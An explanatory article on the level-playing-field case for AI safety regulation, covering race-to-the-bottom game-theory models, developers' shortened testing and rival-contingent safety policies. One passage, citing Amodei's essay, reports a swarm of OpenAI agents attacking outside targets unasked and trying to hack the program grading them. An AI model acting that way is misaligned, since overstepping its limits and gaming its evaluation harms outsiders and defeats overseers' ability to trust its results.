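# Regulation as a level playing field: whether rules protect cautious AI developers from competitors who release faster

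## What is the level-playing-field argument?

The level-playing-field argument is a case for binding safety rules on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). A company that spends longer on tests and safeguards may lose ground to rivals that release sooner. Supporters say a rule that binds all competitors removes the advantage of skipping this work. The argument was at the centre of a public dispute in the United States at the start of December 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had just written that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg*. The term means shaping rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry and not the public.

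The phrase "level playing field" is common in trade policy. The Institute for Government's *UK–EU future relationship* explains it as a set of common rules used mainly to stop businesses in one country from undercutting rivals in another, for instance on workers' rights or environmental protection. In the AI version, the competitors are frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, and they might skimp on safety work. Many of them already have a safety framework, a published policy stating which tests and safeguards they apply at each level of model capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these policies are voluntary, whereas a binding standard is a minimum of safety work that the law requires and can punish a firm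 for omitting.

### What caution costs a developer

Anthropic's decisions in the autumn of 2026 give some idea of what a cautious developer gives up. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It did so to make time to protect the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work) and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the delay is at least six weeks, dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow. While they do that work, they are not making the next model more capable, and the processors that run their tests are not training it.

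A developer can also hold back a capability it already has. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic's measures include a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may do research on future models.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, relays Amodei's reply that the six-week delay is "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. This evidence comes from Anthropic itself, though, and it measures the time Anthropic spent on caution, not what it lost to a competitor.

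Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, listed in general terms what companies give up for safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The list includes money, time, performance (a self-driving car with a speed limit is safer but slower) and revenue from products that a company declines to build, such as certain kinds of facial recognition. A company avoids these losses by cutting corners, which means leaving out, shortening or weakening safety work to save time or money.

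### External harm and the race to the bottom

A firm pays for some of the damage its products do, through lost customers, lawsuits and a worse reputation. The rest of the damage falls on others and is called external harm. Askell and colleagues cite a possible brake fault for which Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles in 2018. A brake failure can injure a pedestrian who never bought the car. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets people make intimate images of someone without consent, where the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to the victim. A firm that bears only part of the damage has reason to spend too little on preventing it, even if it has no competitors.

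Competition adds further pressure when releasing before a rival brings a lasting gain in customers, data or capability, known as a first-mover advantage. Early customers may find it inconvenient to switch, and an early leader can secure scarce chips and researchers. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored this state AI safety law, gives an example of what may follow. Company A tests a model for six months, while Company B tests for three and launches first. Company A loses market share, so it tests its next model for only three months, and later models for two and then one. In such a race to the bottom, each firm lowers its safety effort because its rivals do or might, and all end up making less effort than they would jointly choose.

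Askell and colleagues explain that when one company cuts safety work to gain speed, it improves its own expected position and worsens its competitors', which gives them a reason to cut as well. Once all of them have done so, their relative positions are roughly the same as if none had, but their products are more dangerous.

Ice hockey is a familiar example. The economist Thomas Schelling opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with a 1969 magazine report, published after the player Teddy Green had suffered a severe head injury. In it, one player admitted that going without a helmet was foolish, but said he did it because the others did and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. EconPort, an economics teaching site, explains that a player without a helmet sees and hears slightly better and looks more intimidating, so a team gains an edge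 by leaving helmets off, whatever the other team does. When both teams leave them off, their odds of winning are the same as if both wore helmets, but more players get hurt. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by making a choice that leaves both worse off when both make it.

The comparison between hockey and AI is imperfect because AI developers put other people at risk, whereas a hockey player risks mainly his own head. A rule that suits the players therefore deals with most of the danger in hockey, but the level of safety that AI developers would all happily accept may still be lower than the public would want. Some prisoner's dilemmas among companies also benefit the public. In a price war, all the sellers would prefer high prices, and customers gain because the sellers cannot hold to them. Askell and colleagues point out that antitrust law exists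 partly to keep such competition going. Users of AI gain from fast releases too. A rule that frees developers from a race therefore has to be justified by the harm to everyone else, as well as by evidence that developers feel trapped.

### The five steps

With these concepts in place, the argument comes down to five claims:

1. Caution is costly to the developer that practises it.
2. Rivals gain from that cost, because customers, data or a lead in capability go to whoever moves faster.
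3. The fear of this makes firms cut safety work that they would otherwise do.
4. A rule can bind all the relevant rivals.
5. The burden of the rule does not itself shut out competitors.

Each of these can fail. The benefits of caution might offset its disadvantages, as Amodei partly believes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers, which pushes other companies to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take an interest in it. This is one executive's account of his own firm, but Karpf, a critic, observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the race. A careful company's lead counts against the claim that caution loses, but does not refute it, since the company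 might be further ahead if it had been less careful. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead at many points.

Rivals that release first may not gain a lasting advantage. Followers can learn from the leader's research and enter a market whose customers and regulations they understand better. Askell and colleagues cite work on other industries in which these benefits often outweigh those of being first. They present their own analysis as a set of pessimistic scenarios and do not predict that AI will fit them. They also note that a company far ahead of its nearest rival has less reason to trade safety for speed, so the pressure should be greatest when the leaders are close together.

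Even when releasing early is profitable, firms may not cut safety work. Drug companies profit from selling early, but they do not normally race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible explanation, according to Askell and colleagues, is that regulation, liability and market forces already make these firms bear more of the cost of failure. That is encouraging for supporters of AI rules, but weak safety work can also have causes unrelated to rivals, such as overconfidence in one's own system or poor management. A rule might still help in those cases, but not by levelling the playing field.

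The fourth claim concerns coverage, meaning which developers and models a rule applies to. Amodei, quoted by Stanton, worries that under voluntary promises a single defecting company is enough to endanger the public, and the same worry applies to a law with a gap in it. Companies can move to another country or comply only on paper. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, holds that rules should treat current and potential competitors uniformly, in enforcement as well as in text. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a compulsory risk report that an unwilling developer would find hard to game. If he is right, less conscientious companies would produce the documents without doing the work, and conscientious ones would remain at much the same disadvantage.

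### The rival hypothesis

Critics attack the fifth claim hardest. Their hypothesis is that regulation causes entrenchment, the strengthening of established firms against smaller or new competitors, because some compliance costs are fixed. A fixed compliance cost is about the same whatever the size of the firm. If a compulsory testing programme cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue on it, and a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. A large company may therefore support a rule because it burdens competitors more, a strategy that economists call raising rivals' costs.

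The same rule can level the playing field between existing developers and entrench them against new ones. A testing requirement may stop two large developers from undercutting each other on safety, as its supporters say, but it may also cost so much that a start-up gives up on entering the market, as its critics say.

Karpf agrees that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse, but still objects to letting the industry police itself. A company that wants protection from reckless rivals and a company that wants protection from small ones would both ask for a law, so an observer can learn little from the request alone. Better evidence is whether safety work increases among the firms the rule covers, and whether new firms stop appearing.

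Lawmakers can try to avoid entrenchment by exempting small developers. The RAISE Act, as Bores described it before the governor signed it, applied to companies that spend over $100 million on training the most capable models. But an exemption leaves some models outside the rules. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that users can download and customise. A small firm can release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, as easily as a large firm can. So an exemption that helps with the fifth claim may weaken the fourth, to a degree that depends on how close the exempt models come to the frontier.

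### Equal obligations and equal burdens

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "level". In *Equal rules or equal opportunities?*, a study for the Dutch economic policy bureau CPB, Appelman, Onderstal and colleagues (2003) distinguish two meanings. On a rules-based level playing field, the government treats all firms the same in equal circumstances. On an outcome-based one, all firms have the same expected profit, so the government has to compensate the weaker ones, for instance with subsidies. They conclude that the rules-based kind is desirable, with some exceptions, and that full equality of outcomes never is, though some movement towards it may make sense where markets fail. Tokas (2024), in *The concept of the level playing field in International Economic Law*, takes the compatible view that a level field in trade does not require fully equal regulatory burdens, and that whether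 a difference in burdens makes competition unequal depends on its nature, intensity and source.

Suppose a law requires AI developers to test for 90 days before release. A developer that already tests for 90 days has nothing to add, while one that tests for 30 must add another 60. Both have the same obligation, but the second bears a greater extra burden. This is intended, because that developer was saving time at the expense of safety. A start-up that cannot afford the tests is also at a disadvantage, but because of its size rather than its conduct. Public funding for its tests would reduce the difference in costs without changing the obligation. The level-playing-field argument does not require developers to have equal chances of winning, and a more capable developer can keep its advantage under a common rule.

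The protection also depends on how strict the minimum is. If the law requires three months of testing, Bores's Company A, which prefers six, is still three months behind a competitor that does only the minimum.

The hockey league's helmet rule did not apply equally to all players. According to EconPort, it covered only those who joined from the 1979–80 season onward. Established players could still play without helmets, and the last one who did retired after the 1996–97 season.

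### Release, training and internal use

A rule can apply when a developer offers a model to customers, or earlier, when it trains the model and begins to use it inside the company. A rule that covers only release affects competition for customers but may not slow competition in research, because a developer waiting for permission to sell a model can already use it to develop the next one. This is a significant loophole given that, according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's own model writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems. A developer that keeps a new model from its researchers until it has studied the risks could still fall behind one that does not, even though both obey the same release rule. Amodei therefore wants a compulsory waiting period before models are used internally for research, longer than the 14 days Anthropic has set itself.

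Harm can also come before release. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, attacked outside targets without being asked and tried to hack the program grading them. A law that applied only from the day of sale would have come too late to prevent this.

Rules on internal use, however, are harder to enforce evenly. Anyone can see when a product goes on sale and ask for the test results, but only people inside the company can see what engineers do with an unreleased model. Amodei therefore treats embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access like an employee's, as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Without access of this kind, a developer that kept to the waiting period would have to take its rivals' word that they were doing the same.

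## Why might competition make developers cut safety work?

Whether an AI developer gains by cutting safety work depends on how much a head start is worth, how dangerous it is to rush and who bears the damage. Economists and computer scientists study this with game theory. They write down what each developer would gain or lose from each combination of choices, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. These models can't show how real companies behave, but they do show what must be true for fear of a rival to give a sensible firm a reason to cut corners.

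### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

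A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At enmity 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) suggest that, in commercial terms, enmity may be below 1 because a weak first-mover advantage still leaves the losers with something.

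Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes every precaution, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. Winning that way is worth nearly 0.7 to the second team and letting the leader win is worth 0.5, so it cuts. The leader then has to cut too. This undercutting stops when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.6. To win, the second team would then have to cut its safety to 0.3, and a 30% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 60% chance of the leader's, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

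The most capable team wins in the end, just as it would have if everyone had been careful.

Adding more teams usually leads developers to cut safety further. The reason is clearest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team's own carelessness only matters to it in races it would win anyway, which is one in two with two teams and one in five with five. So as the number of teams grows, the benefit of cutting safety stays the same while the expected harm to the team shrinks.

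Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk. The percentages below come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with enmity set to 1 and maximum capability set to 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

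Two teams that know nothing have to choose one safety level for every situation, and in this case the best choice is to take every precaution. Once they know more, they can cut safety when doing so helps them, such as when they are weak or a rival is close behind. A team with a comfortable lead can't offset this by being more careful, because it was already taking every precaution.

Adding teams to the race can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At enmity 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the formulas give a risk of 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Both figures are low because, when maximum capability is high, skill affects the result much more than skipped precautions do.

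Bova and colleagues also model a smaller prize by adding a windfall clause, a promise by all the developers to give away part of any extremely large profits. If the developers pledge half, and value the donated money as much as their own profits, the effective enmity halves. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety would double to 0.6.

In this model, the race happens once, only one team wins, and any disaster hurts every team equally. But commercial developers release products repeatedly, and several of them can make money at the same time.

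### When speed beats caution

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model the race as many rounds of work. A safe developer moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips precautions and moves at a higher speed s, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Developers meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever approach has earned more. The researchers examine when this copying leads everyone to skip precautions, even though they would all earn more if they were all safe.

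The answer follows from the payoffs in a follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). Suppose the prize for finishing is so large that income along the way hardly matters, and that it is worth 1 per round of work at the safe speed. Two safe developers finish together and get half each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes s times as fast and takes the whole prize, which is worth s per round if there is no disaster. Two unsafe developers split that amount.

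| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s/2, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s. This means the risk has to outweigh what both gain by finishing sooner.

A separate condition determines whether safety spreads by copying. In a large population, it does if a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one against a rival equally likely to be either. Adding up each row of the table gives 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3s).

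When 1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s), all the developers would be better off if they took precautions, but competition leads them not to. If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), this range runs from about 33% to about 78%. When p is below the range, the developers are jointly better off taking the risk, and when it is above, the danger is great enough to keep them careful without outside pressure.

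If the probability of disaster is 60%, two safe developers get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get 0.3 each. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 0.6 and leaves it with nothing, so skipping precautions is the better choice whatever the rival does. The hockey players face the same prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets only 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would get by staying safe. A developer that was sure its rival would be cautious would then be cautious too, and would rush only if it doubted the rival. Skipping precautions stops being the better choice against a safe rival once the probability of disaster, p, exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), or about 67%.

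A smaller speed advantage makes the zone wider. At s = 1.1 it runs from 9% to 70%, because a developer who finishes slightly ahead still wins the entire prize, while the developers as a group gain little from getting the prize about 9% sooner.

"Better for all" here means better for the developers. If a disaster also hurts other people, the public would want caution at a lower probability of disaster than 1 − 1/s, so the range in which developers rush against the public interest is wider than the formula gives. However, Han and colleagues find that the limits stay the same when a disaster hits both racing developers instead of only the careless one.

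The result also depends on the race being short and the prize being large. In a short race, the limits stay the same even if a developer tries to protect itself by starting out safe and then copying its rival's last move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games. In a long race, where the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, Han and colleagues find that safe developers and copiers do better than unsafe ones at the same 60% risk. In some long races, developers are instead more cautious than is best for them.

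In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified AI race based their choices on what their opponent had just done and on their own position, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which weak teams take the most risk when teams know only their own capability. The experiment is some evidence that people naturally reason this way, though it leaves out the boards, lawyers and customers that influence a company's decisions.

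### Releasing early or waiting

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a choice closer to the everyday one facing a company with a nearly finished product. Two firms each decide whether to release in the first of two periods or spend that period testing and release in the second. An unsafe product causes harm as soon as it is on the market. The firm pays for part of the damage and can then withdraw the product. If only one firm releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives.

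The payoff table below applies the paper's formulas to illustrative values. Profits and liability are measured in units of what a monopolist with a safe product earns in one period. Tests detect every unsafe product, and both periods count equally. Each product has a 0.2 chance of being unsafe, the liability is 4.2, and the first mover's later market share is 0.7. The firms use similar methods, so their products tend to have the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5, both products are safe with probability 0.72, both are unsafe with probability 0.12, and each is the only safe one with probability 0.08. The first number in each cell is firm A's expected profit.

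| | Firm B waits | Firm B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A waits | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.296, 0.544 |
| Firm A releases early | 0.544, 0.296 | 0.42, 0.42 |

If both firms wait, neither earns anything in the first period, and the tests then keep unsafe products off the market. Each firm has a 0.72 probability of sharing the market equally and a 0.08 probability of having it to itself, so its expected market share is (0.72 × 0.5) + 0.08 = 0.44.

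If only one firm releases early, it expects to lose 0.04 in the first period, because it earns 0.8 on average but pays 0.2 × 4.2 = 0.84 in liability. In the second period, it has 70% of the market instead of 50% whenever both products are safe. It therefore expects to earn 0.72 × 0.7 + 0.08 = 0.584 in that period, for a total of 0.544. The firm that waited gets 0.72 × 0.3 + 0.08 = 0.296. If both release early, they split the first-period loss and then share the market equally, so each gets 0.42.

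Firm A does better by releasing early if B waits (0.544 against 0.44) and also if B releases early (0.42 against 0.296). B faces the same choice. Both therefore release early and get 0.42 each, although each would have got 0.44 if both had waited.

The firms lose only 0.04 between them, but the public may lose much more. If both firms wait, no unsafe product reaches customers. If both release early, there is a 28% chance that at least one unsafe product reaches them. Suppose an unsafe product serving the whole market would do total damage of 10, of which the firm pays 4.2. The expected external harm is then 0.2 × 5.8 = 1.16, before counting what customers gain from an extra period of use.

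The result depends heavily on the first mover's market share. With the other values unchanged, releasing early is the best choice whatever the rival does if the share is above about 56%, and waiting is best if it is below about 53%. In between, each firm does best by doing what the other does. At 55%, for example, a firm that expects its rival to wait gets 0.44 by waiting too and 0.436 by moving first, so it waits. If it expects its rival to release, it gets 0.42 by following at once and 0.404 by holding back, so it releases. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. Both firms would prefer to wait, and would do so if each could count on the other to wait.

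Similar technology adds to the pressure when tests are perfect. If two products share their strengths and faults, they are more likely to both be safe. The firms have to divide the market only when both products are safe, so a head start matters more often.

The same model can also make firms wait too long, when tests are poor and the products are so similar that a firm can learn from its rival's release whether its own product is safe. Each firm would then like the other to go first. Suppose the products share all their faults, tests detect only three quarters of unsafe products and the liability is 6.5, with the other values as before. By the paper's formulas, each firm gets about 0.12 if both wait and 0.15 if both release early. If only one releases early, it gets 0.06 and the one that waits gets 0.24. Each firm therefore prefers to wait whatever the other does, even though they would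 earn more in total if one of them released. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, the typical problem changes from racing to waiting too long. When that chance is high enough, waiting is the right choice, and firms would hold back even if they decided together.

Firms in this second situation are wasting profits, but the delay may benefit the public if an unsafe product would do great damage for which the firm would not be liable.

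### How far to go, and how fast

Three papers from 2026 cover how fast companies develop AI as well as how fast they release it. In all three, the danger comes from making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at one company ruins every company.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three developers during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. Developers that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Delay reduces the danger because it gives safety research more time to produce results before each new level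 of capability.

In this calculation, the racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. Gan takes the racing figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of the contest until racing developers behave as the scenario assumes, so these figures are inputs rather than findings. Taking 69 months would also require the developers to cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power, which is close to stopping it. If the rule can delay them by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

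Gan's paper explains why developers race by looking at how each one decides whether another month of delay would remove enough danger to be worth it. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. Developers deciding together would accept the delay if it removed at least 0.25 percentage points of hazard, to make up for getting their money later. A racing developer requires 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 because a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

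Changing either of these incentives would slow the race considerably. Without a reward for arriving first, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If developers still competed for that reward but each counted all the danger it adds, the chance would fall to 33%. Removing the reward therefore accounts for most of the total reduction from changing both incentives if it is done first, but less than half if it is done second.

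A careful developer can't achieve much alone in this model. Its rivals slow down only partly, and if the prize is small compared with the rest of their business, a little restraint by one developer leads them to speed up. Publishing every discovery immediately would do more, because no developer could then get ahead. Gan finds that developers would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real open releases are delayed and incomplete, so some of the advantage remains.

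In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers that each advance at a fixed speed until they decide to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and the risk of disaster lasts as long as at least one of them keeps advancing. If the firms can see each other stop, they both stop no later than the point at which either would stop if its rival already had. Suppose a month's progress would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still, but carries a 2% risk of disaster. The firm continues. Once the risk reaches 3%, it would stop if its rival had stopped, and it knows the rival reasons the same way. It can therefore stop first, confident that the rival will notice and follow. The firms may still stop later than a monopolist would have.

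If news of a stop travels too slowly, neither firm can rely on that response, and both may race on until disaster is certain. Distrust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version where both firms would rather stop immediately, but each suspects that the other might be a firm that never stops. They find that low trust always leads to disaster, while with moderate trust the firms may stop at once or race on. At moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to let the rival go first, but stopping works again once detection is fast enough.

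The finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge raises the risk need not conflict with this, because it concerns a different kind of knowledge. A developer has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but a reason to stop if it learns that a rival has stopped. Information about safety measures could therefore help even where information about capability does harm, if one can be published without revealing the other.

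*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms that can vary their speed or pause while safety knowledge catches up in the background. Danger arises only when the most advanced model is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, both firms race at full speed, and they cannot sustain a mutual slowdown if they start level. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Pacing is favoured when safety knowledge advances faster and when the firms are more patient.

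Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors (2026) assume that the industry as a whole has a fixed amount of resources. In Gan's summary, they find that dividing those resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Gan instead assumes that each new developer brings its own computing power, and finds that the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If each additional developer also adds a fixed amount of danger, each may do less capability research as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five. Apart from the exception in Armstrong and colleagues' model, then, the models all find that adding developers increases haste or risk.

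### When competition rewards safety

In all of these models, testing and precautions take time and don't attract customers. But a bank or a hospital might well pay more for an AI system that makes fewer dangerous mistakes. If so, developers would compete on safety as they do on price.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which competition raises safety. One developer supplies a language model to several companies that use it in their own products. For example, a travel agency might use it in a chatbot, and would lose reputation or face a penalty if the chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Companies can reduce these losses by giving the model extra safety training. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads them to do more of this training than would maximise their industry's profits.

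An example using the paper's profit formula shows why. Two agencies sell fairly similar products (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) in a market of size 1,000, at a cost of 0.4 per unit. Safety training costs 25 and lowers the cost per unit to 0.3, because there are fewer accidents to pay for. If neither agency trains its chatbot, each makes a profit of 57.6. If only one does, it makes 61.0 after paying for the training, while the other falls to 51.4 because it loses customers. The other agency therefore does better by training its chatbot too, and both end up with 53.4. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but here competition pushes both agencies to become safer, which lowers their profits and benefits their customers.

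The calculation treats safety as a cost saving. In this type of market, customers who will pay 0.1 more per unit for a safer product have the same effect on sales and profits as a cost saving of 0.1. The result therefore also holds when customers will pay more for safety, as long as they can tell which product is safer.

However, the companies in this example use AI, and a frontier developer is in the position of their supplier. Tsoy finds that the supplier may invest too little in safety, because its fees do not cover all the value that its safety work creates for others. The model also covers only everyday faults, such as toxic language and bad advice, and leaves out the catastrophic risks that the race models are mostly about.

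Customers have reason to pay for their own safety but much less reason to pay for other people's. Someone who wants to make intimate images of another person will prefer a system without safeguards, and competition for that customer lowers safety. Competition also rewards safety only if buyers can judge it before they choose a product. If they can't tell a model tested for six months from one tested for three, the extra months of testing bring in no revenue.

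Sometimes customers learn that a product is safe only by watching others use it. Choi and colleagues note that the first mover's larger share in their model can be read as a premium for a product already known to be safe. Customers who prefer safe products would then reward the firm that released first, even though it did not know whether its product was safe. If customers instead insisted on tested products, the incentive would reverse. In the payoff table above, the firm that waits gets 30% of the market. If it were sure of getting 48%, waiting would be better whatever its rival did.

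### The quantities that matter

The reward for being first has the clearest effect. The models represent it as enmity, market share or the odds of a prize, and in all of them developers rush more when the reward is larger. In Gan's calculation, halving the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%. A developer gains less from a short lead if its customers can easily switch to a better model next month.

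Whether firms race also depends on their liability, the part of the damage that each firm pays for itself. In the payoff table, if liability is 4 or less, the two firms lose nothing by releasing early, even if they decide together. At 4.2 they are certain to race, and above 5.44 each firm prefers to wait whatever the other does.

In Han and colleagues' model, private and common interests conflict when the risk is in the middle of the range, because a small risk is worth taking and an extreme one deters everyone. But developers act on the risk they perceive. If s is 1.5 and the true risk is 50%, a developer that estimates it at 20% will rush because it thinks rushing is best for everyone, and reassurance about its rivals won't change that.

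A firm that releases early to gain market share gives up useful information it could have learned from more testing, provided the tests are good. When tests are poor, the firm may learn more by watching its rival's customers, which gives it a reason to let the rival release first.

The pressure to cut safety work also depends on whether competitors and customers can see that work. Developers can more easily match each other's restraint when they can observe it quickly, and customers can reward a firm for making a safer product if they can recognise one. If neither group can see a developer's safety work, that developer bears the full loss from releasing later.

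## Does caution cost AI developers their position?

In the race models, developers rush when rivals are close behind and the reward for coming first is large. The leading AI companies have been in roughly that position since 2025. Several of them have shortened tests, published safety documents late or weakened a promise, but it is harder to show that they did so because of their rivals.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. Eight people familiar with the process told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough as OpenAI faced pressure to release quickly and keep its competitive edge. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. For o3, released that April, some testers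 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation may explain part of the change. Software can repeat thousands of known tests overnight, but it is less likely to find a danger that nobody has thought to test for. The number of days is therefore only a rough measure of safety work. The newspaper's report is more useful for understanding the cause, because people close to the tests linked the change to competition.

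Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released models before publishing the safety documents that normally accompany them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and about three weeks later published its model card, which describes the model's tests and known limits. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini products, told the news site TechCrunch that Google regarded the first release as experimental and had already tested the model for safety. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the model's first customers had no way to check the results.

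A company that publishes its documents late may still have tested properly, and neither case shows that a rival's release determined the timetable. But while the documents are missing, buyers cannot reward the more careful developer.

Anthropic has also released a model without keeping an earlier promise. In 2023 it promised to define each level of its safety system before reaching the level below it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with "level 3" protections, because its evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the company had not fully defined level 4 by then. It had set broad capability thresholds, but not the promised detailed tests for early warning signs. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed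 how the levels worked. Competition may have played a part, but a company can also drop a promise because it was badly designed.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

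Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In earlier versions, the company promised to hold back models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough protections. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

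There are safety reasons for such clauses. If a rival already sells a system that helps people make weapons, a second company prevents less harm by withholding a similar one. A careful company that stops may also leave careless ones to build the most advanced systems. But every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the others. If all their promises lapse when one company breaks its own, a single careless release can weaken them all.

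These policies are better evidence than anonymous accounts of shortened tests because the companies themselves cite their rivals as the reason. But the policies only show what the companies have allowed themselves to do, and they may not have done all of it.

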